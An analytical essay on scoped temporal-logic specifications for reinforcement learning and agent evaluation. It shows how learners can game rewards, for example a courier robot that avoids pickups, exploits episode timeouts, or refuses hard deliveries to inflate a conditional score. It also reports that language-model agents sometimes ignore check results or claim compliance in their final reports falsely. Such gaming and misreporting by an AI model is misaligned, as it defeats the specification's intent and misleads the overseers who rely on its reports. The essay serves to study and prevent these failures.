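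A smaller λ can make deliveries worthwhile. In a simplified version, the robot receives a bonus of λ for satisfying the formula and a reward of *v* for a delivery. Under "after until", working earns *v* + 0.95λ and waiting earns λ, so the robot works only if *v* is more than 0.05λ. With a bonus of 100, a delivery has to be worth more than 5. If an engineer keeps raising the bonus to make a careless robot more careful, the robot eventually stops working.

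Shah and colleagues raised λ until further increases made little difference to how well the agents did on the formula, settling on 50, 100 and 300 in their three environments. That method suits their tasks, which can't be satisfied by waiting because the agent must keep visiting certain places and avoid others. With an optional scope, the same procedure would push the learner towards avoiding the opening event. Their baseline agents failed in the opposite way, collecting the ordinary reward and ignoring the formula.

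### Episodes that run out of time

A training episode is only a finite piece of a run. Voloshin and colleagues point out that such a piece can give evidence that an LTL formula holds but generally cannot prove it. On the finite-trace reading, a timeout during a trip means that R never occurred, so the "between" scope ignores the trip.

The time limit makes policy (d) easier to learn than it looks, because the robot doesn't have to refuse to dock. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and a trip takes 40. If the robot picks up a parcel at step 170, it can't reach the dock in time, so it may use the wet corridor on that trip without penalty. To exploit this, the learner has to know how late it is. Bacchiani's agents, for example, observe the time as well as the state of the environment. An agent that can't observe the time can't tell the last trip from the others, although it could still learn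 to travel slowly with a soaked parcel.

The robot can also use the deadline to avoid failing after an accident. Policy (c) fails on 5% of its runs because the robot docks after getting the parcel wet. If the robot instead drives around until the episode ends, "between" holds on those runs too, and the score rises from 0.95 to 1. The robot would then look well trained on 95% of its runs and merely late on the other 5%.

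The two scopes become equivalent if the program records a docking at the last step of every episode. Every interval then closes, and "between" gives the same verdict on the wet corridor as "after until". The change is harsher for requirements that something must happen, because every trip that the deadline interrupts before the handover counts as a failure. A robot under such a rule should learn to stop picking up parcels when too little time is left. That may be what the owner wants, if the next shift collects the parcels.

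Giving the reward step by step adds another weakness, because a late violation loses little reward. Suppose the robot waits in its dock for 149 steps, picks up a parcel at step 150 and enters the wet corridor at step 151. It receives 1 for each of the first 150 steps, or 150 of a possible 200 points, even though the run violates the formula. Voloshin and colleagues' discounting limits this error but doesn't remove it. With γ at 0.99, the scaled return of the violating run is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 0.78, although the robot satisfies the formula with probability 0.

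Their error bound shows why optional scopes in particular are affected. The gap between the scaled return and the true probability is at most log(1/γ) times the average number of accepting visits on runs that violate the formula. For F handover that number is zero, because the automaton accepts only after the handover. For an optional scope it includes every step spent waiting for the opening event. Choosing γ closer to 1 reduces the error, to about 0.14 in the example if γ is 0.999. A single reward at the end of the episode avoids the error but gives the learner less information along the way.

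### Scores that grow with distance from the opening event

If the reward depends only on whether the formula is true or false, an agent that avoids the pickup gets the same reward as one that complies perfectly. Some methods use a graded score instead, which can give avoidance the higher reward.

Li, Vasile and Belta, in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, introduced Truncated Linear Temporal Logic, which gives every formula a number, its *robustness*, written ρ. A positive number means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative number means that it violates it, and the size of the number is the margin. The agent receives the number as a reward at the end of the run. The rules that matter for a scoped formula are these:

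- The condition "f is less than c" scores c − f.
- ¬φ scores −ρ(φ).
- G φ scores the lowest value of ρ(φ) over the run, and F φ scores the highest.
- φ ∧ ψ scores the lower of the two values.
- φ → ψ scores max(−ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)).

The last rule pays the agent for being far from φ.

In the courier's case, suppose *pickup* is true when the robot is less than 1 metre from the centre of the parcel shelf. The robustness of *pickup* is then 1 minus that distance in metres. The robustness of ¬wet is the robot's distance from the corridor when it is outside, and minus its depth in the corridor when it is inside. The table gives the robustness of G(pickup → G ¬wet) for four invented runs.

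| Run | Score | Satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stays 9 m from the shelf's centre, 8 m outside the pickup zone | at least 8 | yes |
| Comes within 3 m of the centre, then turns back | at least 2 | yes |
| Picks up a parcel 0.5 m from the centre, then keeps at least 1 m from the corridor, and no more than 1 m at the closest point | 1 | yes |
| Picks up a parcel 0.5 m from the centre, then drives 2 m into the corridor | −0.5 | no |

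In the first run, the robot never goes near the shelf, so the left side of the implication scores −8 at every step, and the implication scores at least 8. In the third run, the robot is inside the zone at pickup, so the score can't exceed the robot's margin from the corridor, which is 1. Both runs satisfy the formula, but the learner receives at least eight times as much reward for the first. The third run would score lower even if its dry route were perfectly reliable.

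The score also understates the violation. In the fourth run, the robot goes 2 metres into the corridor but scores only −0.5, because the implication takes the higher of −0.5 and −2. The score can't fall below −1, the value at the centre of the zone, however deep the corridor is. A robot that picks up its parcel at the edge of the zone and then soaks it scores almost zero.

Units also affect the score. If the program measures distance from the shelf in centimetres and distance from the corridor in metres, staying away scores 800. Li and colleagues rescaled their robot's gripper scores to match its position scores, so that all parts of the formula would count equally during learning. Rescaling shrinks the advantage of staying away but doesn't reverse it.

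Their own tasks contain conditional clauses, but an agent can't exploit these by avoiding the condition, because other clauses require the condition to occur. In one task, a robot arm must put a slice of bread into a toaster. One clause requires that whenever the hand reaches the slot, the gripper stays open from the next step on. Another requires the hand to reach the slot eventually. If the hand stays away, the second clause scores low, and so does the whole formula, since a conjunction takes the lower value. In a simulated task with three goals, one clause forbids the arm from returning to a goal it has visited, and another requires it to visit all three.

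In both simulated tasks, the robustness reward gave the fastest learning and the best final result of the rewards compared, judged by robustness itself, although a carefully tuned hand-written reward came close on the simpler task. These results show that graded scores can teach an agent a temporal task, but the experiments don't test what happens when a formula contains a conditional clause and nothing else forces the condition to occur.

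### Conditions in published learning tasks

Jackermeier and Abate tested their agent on 16 complex tasks that can be completed in finite time, with some formulas that force the agent into the scope and others that let it stay out. Ten tasks contain restrictions of the form ¬x U y, such as "avoid green until you reach yellow", but no conditional. Because the until is strong, the agent can't satisfy these restrictions by never reaching y. Three tasks only require visits in some order. The other three contain a condition that the agent can avoid meeting.

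| Task | The avoidable condition | DeepLTL: success rate, steps | GCRL-LTL: success rate, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach letter *h*, then *i*, on a grid of letters | stepping on *a*, *b*, *c* or *d* before *h* creates a duty to visit *e*, *f* and *g* in order | 1.00, 9.5 | 1.00, 25.6 |
| Drive to a yellow zone | entering green or blue first creates a duty to reach magenta before yellow | 0.98, 106 | 0.89, 137 |
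| Reach yellow, or an overlap of green and blue and then orange | entering blue first creates a duty to reach magenta | 1.00, 37 | 0.64, 18 |

GCRL-LTL is an earlier method that learns to reach one place at a time and combines these skills according to the formula. The results give success rates and average step counts, but not how often an agent met the condition and fulfilled the duty. So the three success rates in the DeepLTL column could come from agents that handle the condition well, agents that never meet it, or a mixture.

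On the conditional task in the letter grid, both methods succeeded every time, but GCRL-LTL took 2.7 times as many steps as DeepLTL, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 times as many on the other four letter tasks. DeepLTL averaged 9.5 steps on the conditional task, between its 7.3 for a task with two letters and its 12.2 for one that needs four. An agent that met the condition would have to visit five letters. It seems likely that the DeepLTL agent usually avoided the four trigger letters while the GCRL-LTL agent often stepped on them, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

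If so, the DeepLTL agent behaved correctly. It found the shortest way to satisfy the formula, and Jackermeier and Abate train it to be efficient. On the grid, the instruction is a puzzle, and avoiding the trigger letters is a good solution. In a delivery robot, the same behavior would be a fault, but the success rate would be the same.

A formula from their tests on staying in a region also lets the agent avoid its condition. It requires the agent to end up in green or magenta for good, and to visit blue after every visit to green or yellow. If the coloured zones don't overlap, an agent that settled in green would have to keep leaving for blue, so it has to settle in magenta. If it gets there without touching green or yellow, it never faces the condition. The reported measure is the average time the agent stays in its final region, which is 570 steps for DeepLTL and 380 for GCRL-LTL. This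 measure doesn't depend on whether the agent faced the condition.

### Experiments with avoidable triggers

Bacchiani's experiments come closest to directly testing whether agents avoid a condition when they can. In his FrozenLake example, the agent can take the route through *act* and *reset* or an equally short one that avoids *act*. The automaton for the clause about *act*, like the courier's, starts in an accepting state.

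He trained agents with three kinds of reward: the game's own reward without the formula, a single reward at the end for satisfying the formula, and that same end reward plus extra rewards for progress. He ran each kind 50 times with different random seeds. The agents used Q-learning, with random actions falling from 30% to 2% of steps, and trained until their learned values matched the exact optimum or they reached the largest training budget. He repeated the main comparison with SARSA to check whether the result depended on the algorithm.

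Bacchiani classifies the FrozenLake result as *matched excess*, his term for cases in which equally successful agents differ in how vacuously they satisfy a clause, and the kind of reward affects the difference. Other environments with conditional clauses gave different results:

| Environment | Conditional clause | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | after *act*, visit *reset* | matched excess |
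| Taxi | after a maintenance warning, visit the maintenance location | invariance |
| Grid with bombs | after a dangerous streak of bomb contacts, avoid the bomb at the next step | learnability split |
| Grid with a moving enemy | after coming close to the enemy, get away from it | learnability split |

*Invariance* means that the clause plays the same role under every kind of reward, because the map or the rules of the environment determine that role. In a *learnability split*, a policy that satisfies the formula exists, but under some kinds of reward the agent doesn't learn it or needs far more training. For the courier, then, an accepting start state doesn't determine the outcome by itself. The agent may be able to exploit the loophole, the environment may prevent it, or the agent may fail to learn how.

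FrozenLake differs from the courier's situation in two ways. First, *act* is an inner trigger, not an event that opens a scope, though this makes little difference to the reward. More importantly, both routes in FrozenLake are equally short and the agent can always complete either one, so the experiment shows which of two tied solutions a learner settles on. In the courier's building, avoidance is strictly better, which should make it more common. However, Bacchiani's environments are small enough to solve exactly, and larger ones may behave differently.

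The argument that a learner will exploit one of the catalogue's optional scopes is therefore mainly theoretical. The start state accepts and waiting there is safe, so a learner that maximises reward should learn to wait. A direct test would train agents on two forms of the same scoped requirement, one that makes the opening event optional and one that requires it, and count how often each agent triggers the event. The task inside the scope would need some risk of failure, since otherwise Bacchiani's theorem allows both agents to learn the same policy.

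## When the opening event should be required

Many rules govern how to do something without requiring it. A run without the opening event ought to pass these rules, so the optional form suits them. But a learner whose only task is an optional scoped formula will probably learn to stay out of the scope.

### Rules about how, not whether

Phan and colleagues take an example from a hospital. After a physician has ordered a blood transfusion, staff must confirm that there is a signed consent form before they infuse any blood. The scope is "after the order" and the pattern inside it is precedence. If one confirmation covers all later units of blood, the formula is

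¬order W (order ∧ (¬infuse W consent)).

Most patients need no blood, and their visits satisfy the formula because no order occurs. If a strong until replaced the first weak until, all of those visits would violate the formula. In a hospital that orders blood for 40 of every 1,000 patients (an invented figure), the staff could satisfy the strong version on at most 4% of visits without ordering unnecessary transfusions.

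The same holds for inner triggers. Under another of the hospital's rules, staff who interrupt an infusion because they suspect a reaction to the blood must resume it unless the physician cancels the order. If the rule also required the trigger, every transfusion would have to include a suspected reaction.

With the optional form, the consent rule is true even if a nurse infuses blood that no physician ordered, because the scope never opens. The hospital should close this gap with a second rule, ¬infuse W order, which forbids infusion before an order, rather than by requiring an order in every visit. With both rules in force, patients receive blood only after an order and then a confirmed consent form, and a visit without a transfusion still passes.

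Exceptions are a second way for a run to pass without testing the rule. For example, staff may waive the consent form if a patient arrives unconscious and the physician decides that the patient must have blood. In PROPEL, the specifier chooses whether such an event counts anywhere in the run, only inside the scope, only before a violation, or only when it is both inside the scope and before a violation. Phan and colleagues required both for the consent rule, so the run still fails if staff start an infusion without consent and only then find that the patient is unconscious.

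They also leave to future work what a checker should report when a process satisfies a property only because every run ends in the exception. They think verifiers would want to know, since verifiers presumably expected the ordinary case to occur. The remedy is the same as for a scope that never opens, which is to count separately the runs that passed through the exception.

### A rule as the whole objective

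The consent rule works in a hospital because the staff already want to treat their patients, and the formula only restricts how they order blood. A reinforcement learner has no incentive to order blood unless the reward provides one. If the consent rule were its whole objective, its best policy would be never to order blood, just as the courier's best policy was to stay in its dock.

The usual compromise keeps the rule optional and adds a separate goal that the agent can't reach without the opening event. For a patient with a dangerously low haemoglobin level, the goal might be to return the level to a safe range. Call the rule φ, the opening event Q, and the goal g. If every run the agent could produce satisfies F g → F Q, then any run that satisfies φ ∧ F g also satisfies φ ∧ F Q. The agent has to open the scope to reach the goal, but it is rewarded for the patient's recovery, not for placing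 the order.

This arrangement can fail if the agent reaches the goal without Q ever occurring, for example by infusing blood without an order, or if it reaches the goal first and opens the scope afterwards. On the invented run "infuse, recovered, order", the goal and the order both occur, and the consent rule is true because no infusion follows the order. The condition F g → F Q is therefore too weak. The designer should check that every run the agent could produce satisfies ¬g W Q, which means that the goal never comes before the opening event.

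A harder problem is that the goal may not make sense on every run. Patients with a normal haemoglobin level need no blood, so the goal also has to be conditional. The requirement that a low level later becomes safe is a response pattern with its own trigger, G(low → F safe), and the agent may be able to avoid this trigger as well. If *low* means that a test has shown a low value, an agent that decides which tests to order can satisfy the goal by ordering none. If the hospital tests every patient on admission, the agent can't avoid the trigger this way. A chain of conditional goals therefore has to end in an event that the agent doesn't control, or in something that it must do on every run.

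Too much weight on the rule can also make the agent give up the goal, as with the courier's bonus for obeying the formula.

### How the two scores are related

For a scope that Q opens, the probability of satisfying the optional form splits into two parts:

1. Every run either contains Q or does not, so P(φ) = P(φ ∧ F Q) + P(φ ∧ ¬F Q).
2. If Q never occurs, φ is true. The second term is therefore just the probability that Q never occurs, which is 1 − P(F Q).
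3. Hence P(φ) = P(φ ∧ F Q) + 1 − P(F Q).

For "after Q", P(φ ∧ F Q) is the probability of satisfying the form that requires Q to occur. For "between" and "after until", Q can occur without opening an interval, so the scope's witness formula must replace F Q. The derivation is otherwise the same.

The two scores thus differ by 1 − P(F Q). If the agent can't influence whether Q occurs, this difference is the same for every policy, so the policies rank in the same order under both forms.

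Suppose a robot must leave the building after an alarm sounds. The alarm sounds on 30% of runs (an invented figure), whatever the robot does.

| Policy | Optional form | Requiring form |
|---|---|---|
| Always leaves after the alarm | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Leaves after the alarm with probability 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Never leaves | 0.70 | 0 |

The second policy beats the third by 0.27 in both columns, but either column alone can be misleading. A robot that ignores every alarm has a 70% success rate under the optional form, while a flawless robot has a 30% success rate under the requiring form.

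The margin between good and bad policies shrinks as the alarm becomes rarer. If it sounds on 1% of runs, the second policy scores 0.999 under the optional form and the third 0.990. In a test of 100 runs, the probability that the alarm never sounds is about 0.37, and then both policies pass every run. A loss that the robot takes on every run, such as from staying close to the exit, doesn't shrink in the same way. If this loss is 0.01 per run, ignoring the alarm becomes the better policy under either form.

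The equivalence no longer holds once the robot can influence the alarm. The formula doesn't distinguish a robot that disconnects the smoke detector from one that prevents every fire, because both satisfy the optional form with certainty. The optional form is therefore right for opening events that everyone wants to be rare, such as fires, crashes and suspected reactions, provided the agent can't merely suppress the signal. When the opening event is part of the job, as *pickup* is for the courier, a run without it is a failure, and the specification should require either the event itself or a goal that depends on it.

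### Scoring only the runs in which the scope opened

Neither score in the table directly shows how the robot behaves when the alarm sounds. The conditional probability does:

P(φ | F Q) = P(φ ∧ F Q) / P(F Q).

The probability of success given an alarm is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9 for the robot that leaves with probability 0.9, and 0 for the robot that never leaves. Neither number depends on how often the alarm sounds. An evaluator can estimate this probability by discarding the runs without an alarm and computing the fraction of successes among the rest.

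Researchers in probabilistic model checking have studied conditional probabilities in Markov decision processes, models in which an agent chooses actions and chance determines what follows. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) introduced cpCTL, a temporal logic that can express "the probability of φ given ψ is at most *a*". For a fixed policy, this probability is the probability that both φ and ψ hold divided by the probability that ψ holds. Finding the policy that maximizes it is harder because the agent's choices affect both probabilities, and dividing their separate maximums does not generally give the largest ratio. The first algorithms took exponential time. In *Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently* (2014), Baier, Klein and colleagues presented a polynomial-time algorithm for cases where φ and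 ψ both have the form "the run reaches one of these states".

One use Baier and colleagues intend is to let the condition describe how the environment behaves, then ask how the system performs under that assumption. The alarm example fits this use. The measure becomes unreliable when the agent itself decides whether the condition holds.

Suppose half of a courier's deliveries are easy and half are hard (the figures are again invented), and the courier can tell which before it picks up the parcel. It always keeps the parcel dry on an easy delivery and does so with probability 0.5 on a hard one. The scope opens at pickup.

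| Policy | Scope opens | Optional | Requiring | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every delivery | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accept only easy deliveries | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accept none | 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The courier raises its conditional score from 0.75 to 1 by turning down the hard half of its deliveries, without handling any parcel better. The measure rules out a policy of never accepting deliveries, because a conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability 0 and the maximum ranges only over policies that sometimes meet the condition. But a courier that accepts one easy delivery in a million also scores 1.

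The method Baier and colleagues use to compute the maximum shows why. When a run reaches a state from which the condition can no longer occur, the method sends the run back to the start, as if it had never happened. The courier can therefore refuse every hard delivery and draw again until it gets an easy one, without the refusals counting against it.

Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, avoid these restarts, which create loops that slow the computation down. They ask whether some policy reaches a conditional probability of at least λ, and show that the answer is yes exactly when, among policies that sometimes open the scope, the largest value of

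P(φ ∧ F Q) − λ · P(F Q)

is at least 0. Repeating the test while halving the range of possible values of λ then finds the maximum. They describe the problem as having two objectives, which are to make φ and F Q true together as often as possible and to make F Q true as rarely as possible. The second objective is the weakness of the measure, written out as a formula. With λ at 0.75, an easy delivery adds 0.25 to the expression and a hard one subtracts 0.25 on average, so the best policy refuses the hard ones.

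Adding the constant λ to the expression doesn't change which policy is best, and it puts all three measures into one form:

P(φ ∧ F Q) + *d* · (1 − P(F Q)).

Here *d* is the credit the agent receives for a run in which the scope never opens. Setting *d* = 1 gives the optional form, and *d* = 0 gives the requiring form. Maximising the conditional probability amounts to setting *d* to the highest conditional probability any policy can reach, which is 1 for the courier. An agent that knows its probability of success should open the scope whenever that probability is greater than *d*.

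A designer can therefore choose *d* directly by deciding how bad a refused delivery is compared with a wet parcel. At *d* = 0.25, the courier should accept every delivery (0.75, against 0.625 for accepting only easy ones). At *d* = 0.6, it should refuse the hard ones. The requiring form implies that a wet parcel is no worse than a refused delivery, which may be false. Under that form, the courier should accept even a delivery with a 1% chance of staying dry.

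Conditional measures of how well an agent performs, such as the average time a robot takes to leave the building once the alarm has sounded, are harder to optimise than the conditional probability that it succeeds. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) showed in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* that deciding whether any policy exceeds a given conditional average is PSPACE-complete even in models without loops, so an efficient general algorithm is very unlikely. For conditional probabilities in such models, Češka and colleagues' test takes linear time.

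An evaluator who publishes a conditional score should also publish the share of runs in which the scope opened. "Dry on 50 of 50 pickups in 100 runs" and "dry on 75 of 100 pickups in 100 runs" describe the two couriers more fairly than "100%" and "75%". Alternatively, the evaluator can start every test run with the parcel already on board. All agents then face the same mix of easy and hard cases, but the test no longer measures how often they would choose to pick up a parcel.

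### How people read the formulas

A form that requires the opening event can differ by a single operator from one that leaves it optional, and people often misread these operators. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys of students in a university logic course and researchers who work with temporal logic. It says the work began after a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

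Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a formula was true of a given run. They did worst at translating English into formulas, where two groups of students got 47% of the answers wrong and the researchers got 28% wrong. When translating formulas into English, the student groups got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers 15%.

Several of the common errors affect scopes, including reading U as W. About half of the 57 students in one round made this error when they translated formulas into English, as did two of the 29 researchers. Someone who makes it would think that a run without Q satisfies the requiring form of "after Q" as well as the optional one.

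The most frequent error in writing formulas was leaving out a G. For example, Greenman and colleagues list the error of writing G(x → y) instead of G(x → G y). The same mistake in "never wet after pickup" gives G(pickup → ¬wet), which restricts only the step at which the pickup happens. Every run satisfies that formula, since at most one of the courier's propositions is true at a time. Another error on the list, writing "both x and y" for "if x then y", makes an optional condition compulsory.

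The questions were about short formulas describing coloured lights or a toy locomotive, not the catalogue's scoped patterns, so the link to scopes is an inference. The results still suggest the simple precaution of requiring the pickup in a separate clause, which a reader is less likely to overlook. The formula G(pickup → G ¬wet) ∧ F pickup does this and is equivalent to the version with the strong until.

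The catalogue is meant to spare people from writing formulas, but they still have to pick the right scope. In 2003, researchers in Texas tested whether students, researchers and instructors at three universities could do this. Mondragon and Salamah's *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment* contains the materials. After a 30-minute tutorial, the participants read requirements in English and chose a pattern and a scope for each, using the catalogue's website for one set of five and the Prospec tool for the other.

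For six of the ten requirements, the intended scope was "after until". Only 8 of the 180 answers to these six matched the intended pattern and scope. Among the 31 answers that had the intended pattern and either "between" or "after until", 23 had "between". The clearest case is a rule that, from the time maximum braking begins to the time the train stops, a train must not enter a closed gate and must keep a safe distance from the train in front. Fourteen participants chose universality with "between", and three chose it with "after until". The researchers confirmed with the model checker Spin that, under "between", a train that brakes, enters the closed gate and never stops satisfies the rule.

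The participants were new to both tools, and the English sentence doesn't mention a train that never stops, so some of these answers reflect a gap in the wording as much as a misunderstanding of the scopes. Requirements in ordinary language often have such gaps, so a specifier should ask what happens if either the opening or the closing event never occurs.

Even the researchers' own test suite contains a mistake on the second question. For each run, the suite records whether the scope picks out an interval. In one test of absence after the opening event, that event never occurs and P is true throughout. The result is recorded as a violation instead of the expected pass. The formula is true on that run, so the entry is probably a clerical error.

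### Rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents that carry out office tasks by calling software tools often work under written rules such as "check the customer's identity before changing the account". In the catalogue's terms, this rule is existence before R, or equivalently precedence with global scope, as Phan and colleagues note about a similar rule. An agent that never changes the account obeys it. A score that measures only compliance therefore uses the optional form, and the reason to act has to come from the task.

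*SOPBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests agents on operating procedures and constraints, criticises earlier benchmarks for mainly measuring whether the agent finishes the task and overlooking whether it follows the prescribed routine. An agent that changes an account without checking anyone's identity can score well on such a test.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, reports prohibition compliance and task completion separately. Of its 555 tasks, 165 forbid something, such as a particular action or a change to protected data. Sixteen runs over these tasks gave 2,640 trials, and the agent broke no prohibitions in 2,408 (91.2%). In fewer trials did the agent also do everything else the task required, and most failures came from missed steps rather than violations.

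Every run uses the same 165 tasks, so an agent can't improve its figure by choosing which tasks count, as the courier did with easy deliveries. But an agent that gives up early on a task also breaks no prohibition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 91 of 100 trials are free of violations, but in 40 of them the agent never reached the step that the rule governs. The agent then complied in 51 of the 60 trials that did reach it, or 85%. The real adjustment could be much smaller, and counting the trials that reached the governed step would show its size.

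An evaluator needs the trace to check a "before R" rule, unless the final state records when events happened. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) gives agents a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, then checks the final state of the workspace and every connected service against 824 programmed criteria. A final state can show that the agent confirmed a consent form and booked an infusion, but without recorded times it doesn't show which came first.

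A carelessly written formula would also miss two failures that recur in the benchmark. Some agents perform the required check and then ignore its result. If *consent* means "the agent looked for a consent form", such a run satisfies the transfusion rule even when there was no form. Phan and colleagues avoid this by defining the event as confirming that the signed form is present. Other agents claim compliance in their final report whatever happened, so an evaluator should compute the propositions from the record of tool calls and not from the agent's account.
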